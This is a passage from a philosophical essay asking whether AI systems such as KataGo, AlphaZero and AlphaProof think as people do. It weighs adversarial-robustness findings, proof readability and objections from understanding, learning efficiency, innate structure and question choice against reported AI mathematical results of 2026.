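More search helped KataGo, but it still lost most games even with 10 million simulations per move, which take over an hour on a good home computer. A likely reason is that the network misjudges nearly every position with such a ring in the same way, so averaging doesn't remove the error. The danger shows up only when a simulation gets close to the capture.

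KataGo's developers then started a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original attacker stopped winning, but after more training it won 47% of games against the updated KataGo at 4,096 simulations per move, using a slightly different version of the trick.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence further and tried two others:

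- **Training on examples of the attack.** By May 2024, KataGo had practised on many more ring positions. A new attacker that built a larger, oblong ring still won 56% of games, even at 65,536 simulations per move.
- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** The researchers trained an attacker, trained KataGo to beat it, and repeated this nine times. The last attacker won 42% of games at 65,536 simulations. Another new attacker won 81% at 512 simulations but only 4% at 4,096, so search worked much better against some attacks than others.
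- **A different kind of network.** KataGo's network builds up its picture of the board from small neighborhoods, which might explain why it misjudges large rings. The researchers trained a professional-level program with a *vision transformer*, a type of network that can connect distant parts of the board directly. It lost 78% of games at 65,536 simulations.

Since the type of network doesn't seem to be the cause, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, since both sides make the same misjudgment.

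People have blind spots too, so a weakness alone doesn't show much. KataGo's response to correction matters more. Tseng and colleagues write that people can easily explain the defence to novices and find all the variants about equally easy to handle. KataGo learned to deal with the rings it had practised on but not with slightly different ones. A person who sees why a ring is in danger can apply the idea to any ring. So the second premise is doubtful in a respect that seems to matter, even though AlphaZero and people search in broadly similar ways and share many concepts.

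### Whether a strange proof shows strange thinking

No comparable studies exist of AlphaProof's network or weaknesses, so people have mostly judged it by its proofs. In Google DeepMind's 2024 announcement, Gowers called it "very impressive" that the program could find "a non-obvious construction". But a search can find a non-obvious step by trying many steps and checking them quickly, so we can't tell how the program found a step from its being surprising alone.

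A proof in Wieser's 2025 forum thread gives the opposite impression. Timothy Chow posted AlphaProof's Lean solution to a problem from the 2018 Putnam, a competition for university students, because Lean reported an error in it. (A Lean tactic used in the proof had changed since AlphaProof wrote it.) The code is very hard to read. For example, it names two points `a` and `B`, then uses `b` for the assumption that a function sends both to the same place.

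The argument underneath is short and natural. The problem gives a function $f$ from the plane to itself, with some conditions on its derivatives, and asks for a proof that $f$ never sends two different points to the same place. Suppose it did so for the points $p$ and $q$. Let $d = p - q$, and follow $f$ along the straight line from $q$ to $p$ by defining

$$g(t) = d \cdot f(q + t\,d)$$

At $t = 0$, $g$ equals $d \cdot f(q)$, and at $t = 1$ it equals $d \cdot f(p)$, so the two values must be equal. But the conditions on the derivatives make $g$ increase along the whole line, which is a contradiction. To show that $g$ increases, AlphaProof completes the square, as students do with quadratic equations, and handles the case where $p$ and $q$ have the same first coordinate separately.

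Readability is poor evidence about whether a system thinks as people do. AlphaProof's code is ugly because its training rewards any proof that Lean accepts, whether or not the names are helpful. A mathematician could have written the same proof with better names. People also tidy up their proofs before publication, and a language model trained on human papers will write in the same style however it arrives at its ideas.

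Odd steps in a proof are better evidence of how it was found than odd notation is. AlphaProof's pointless induction on the number 12 looks like the product of trial and error, but this is only one example, and students also write down steps that turn out to be useless.

### Whether performance or organization is enough

The third premise was that anything that solves problems this way thinks as people do. The simplest argument for it is that any machine that plays chess well must be thinking. By that standard, the databases of chess endings with seven or fewer pieces would also be thinking, since they play perfectly, yet they only look up stored answers.

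A better argument that these systems think comes from *functionalism*, the view in the philosophy of mind that something is a thought because of the job it does in a larger system, whatever it is made of. On this view, a lookup table doesn't think, because nothing in it does the job of considering a move, but AlphaZero might.

It is difficult to decide how closely a system's organization has to match a person's. "Search guided by learned judgment" describes both AlphaZero and a grandmaster, but a description that included how each learns from a mistake would probably distinguish them. A functionalist can also accept that AlphaZero thinks but deny that it thinks *as people do*.

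Each of the main objections to the third premise is that thinking requires something besides search. The AI proofs of 2026 are relevant to these objections, but most came from general-purpose language models, which may not search in the sense that AlphaZero does. Those proofs can show that a machine can do something, but not that search was enough to do it.

### The objection from understanding

Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025) collected five experts' reactions to the AlphaProof paper when it appeared in November 2025. Ramón López de Mántaras, an AI researcher, thought the result was excellent but said that AlphaProof "does not 'understand' mathematical concepts at all" and couldn't solve entirely new problems. Advanced research involves building theories and introducing new concepts, and he saw no sign that AI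 would manage this in the short or even the medium term.

The forecast failed six months later, when, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), an OpenAI model found a counterexample to a conjecture Erdős had made in 1946 about points in the plane that are exactly one unit apart. King writes that the experts had missed the model's construction, and that a group including Gowers and the mathematician Noga Alon then checked and simplified the proof. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) reports that Gowers called the result a milestone. López de Mántaras may still be right about AlphaProof itself, which solved none of the nine Erdős problems on its own.

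Whether any of these systems understands what it is doing is harder to settle. If understanding a concept means being able to use it correctly in new situations, then understanding comes in degrees and can be tested. By that standard, AlphaZero's network does fairly well with king safety, and KataGo does badly with rings of stones. The 2026 proofs make it much harder to say that no AI system has any understanding in this sense.

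If understanding also requires conscious experience, no mathematical result, including those of 2026, could show whether a system understands. The philosopher John Searle imagined a person who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook without knowing any Chinese. In his view, correct answers don't show understanding.

Two of the other experts, both mathematicians, disagreed in a similar way about creativity. Marta Macho-Stadler said that some problems need a lot of it and that "creativity is a human capacity". Clara Grima thought AlphaProof had shown that a machine can achieve ingenuity, which people had always considered the most human part. The unit distance construction is a good example of creativity if the word means finding ideas that experts missed, though a definition that limits creativity to humans would exclude any machine.

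### The objection from unfamiliar problems

François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in 2019 that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can make a system skilled by giving it enough practice or built-in knowledge. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns tasks it wasn't prepared for. AlphaZero does badly by this standard. It needed millions of games to learn chess and a separate network for Go, and KataGo, a similar Go program, couldn't reliably apply what it had learned about one ring of stones to another.

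In Science Media Centre Spain's collection, the computer scientist Teodoro Calonge said that generative AI succeeds in mathematics by making small changes to solutions it has seen, and that it is very likely to fail on a problem whose solution resembles nothing in its data.

Some evidence from early 2026 supports him. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that one Erdős problem an AI system had "solved" had already appeared as a question in a 2012 Chinese team selection test. Others were open but minor, and were solved with known methods. In *KI in der Mathematik* (Schmitt, Thom and Nikolaus, 2026), written for the Science Media Center Germany, the mathematician Johannes Schmitt says that some of AlphaProof Nexus's solutions were real progress on small questions that people had failed to solve, while others were partial or paralleled existing work that nobody had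 recognized as relevant. He considers them much less significant than the proofs that OpenAI and Anthropic published later in the year.

Those later proofs count against Calonge's prediction, and so does a smaller result reported by Nature. Liam Price, who has no formal training in mathematics, used ChatGPT to solve another Erdős problem with a strategy that surprised specialists.

Chollet's objection holds up better, because it concerns how efficiently a system learns. The 2026 results show that one model can solve hard problems in many areas, whereas each of AlphaZero's networks could play only one game. But language models learn from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so their results don't show that they learn as efficiently as people.

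One reply is that efficiency measures how well something learns, not whether it thinks, since a student who needs a hundred examples still thinks. This is a fair answer to anyone who denies that AlphaZero thinks at all, but it does little to show that AlphaZero thinks as people do.

### The objection from innate structure

Silver and colleagues described AlphaGo Zero as starting from a blank slate (*tabula rasa*). In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, Marcus (2018) argues that such claims are overstated and that AI needs more built-in structure. Many psychologists think that infants are born with some grasp of objects, places and other people. If human thinking depends on this inborn grasp, a system without it doesn't think as people do, however well it searches.

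Marcus is right that AlphaZero didn't start from nothing. Its programmers gave it the rules, the tree search, the PUCT formula and a network suited to grids. But this also weakens the objection, because it means AlphaZero and people both begin with useful structure. The question is then whether the differences matter. A grasp of physical objects may not matter much for chess. McGrath and colleagues found human concepts in a network trained only on chess, without human examples.

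Built-in structure doesn't always have the expected effect. The vision transformer lacked one of KataGo's built-in assumptions about the board but still had the same weakness.

How a mind came about may also matter less than how it works now. If two players choose moves in the same way, but only one was born with part of the method, it seems odd to conclude that only that one thinks.

The 2026 results do little to answer this objection, because the models that produced them had learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which could have supplied much of what infants are supposed to start with. The models' success shows that a machine can do advanced mathematics without innate human instincts, but it doesn't show that people could, or that the machine does mathematics the way people do.

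### The objection from knowing which questions matter

People choose which game AlphaZero plays and give AlphaProof the statements it works on. Some mathematicians think such systems leave out the most important part of mathematical work. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) says the core of research is recognizing which questions matter and which structures are meaningful. It cites the Fields medalist William Thurston, who thought mathematics depends on creating and communicating understanding rather than producing formal arguments. The mathematician David Bessis similarly describes mathematics as a way to develop one's intuition, with written proofs as a means to that end.

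After OpenAI released hundreds of proofs at once, Manon Bischoff wrote in *Schöne neue Mathematik-Welt* that AI proofs are worthless until people understand them. That seems too strong, because a proof in Lean already establishes that a theorem is true, and other mathematicians can safely build on it. But if nobody can follow the proof, mathematicians learn from it only that the theorem is true, not why.

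The mathematician Terence Tao expects proofs to go from scarce to too numerous to handle. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that he thinks mathematicians would still have to decide which results matter and what research should aim for. Laura Schmitt's *Macht KI bald Mathematik ohne Menschen?* (2026) reports that three mathematicians at the University of Vienna held a similar view after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They agreed that mathematics had changed forever but was more than problem solving.

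As an objection to the third premise, however, this sets too high a standard for thinking. Contestants at the Mathematical Olympiad and most students don't choose their questions, yet nobody doubts that they are thinking. Choosing good questions may be necessary for being a great mathematician but not for thinking.

It is a better objection to the claim that AI can now do everything mathematicians do. Johannes Schmitt says that current models are still not very strong at developing good mathematical ideas, opening up new areas of research or writing up their results clearly, though he expects future models to manage all three. The famous proofs of 2026 don't show that AI can choose good questions, because people had already posed the problems. Riemann had posed his 167 years earlier. The new result about the zeta function that Claude found while working on the Riemann hypothesis is a small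 exception, since nobody had asked for it.
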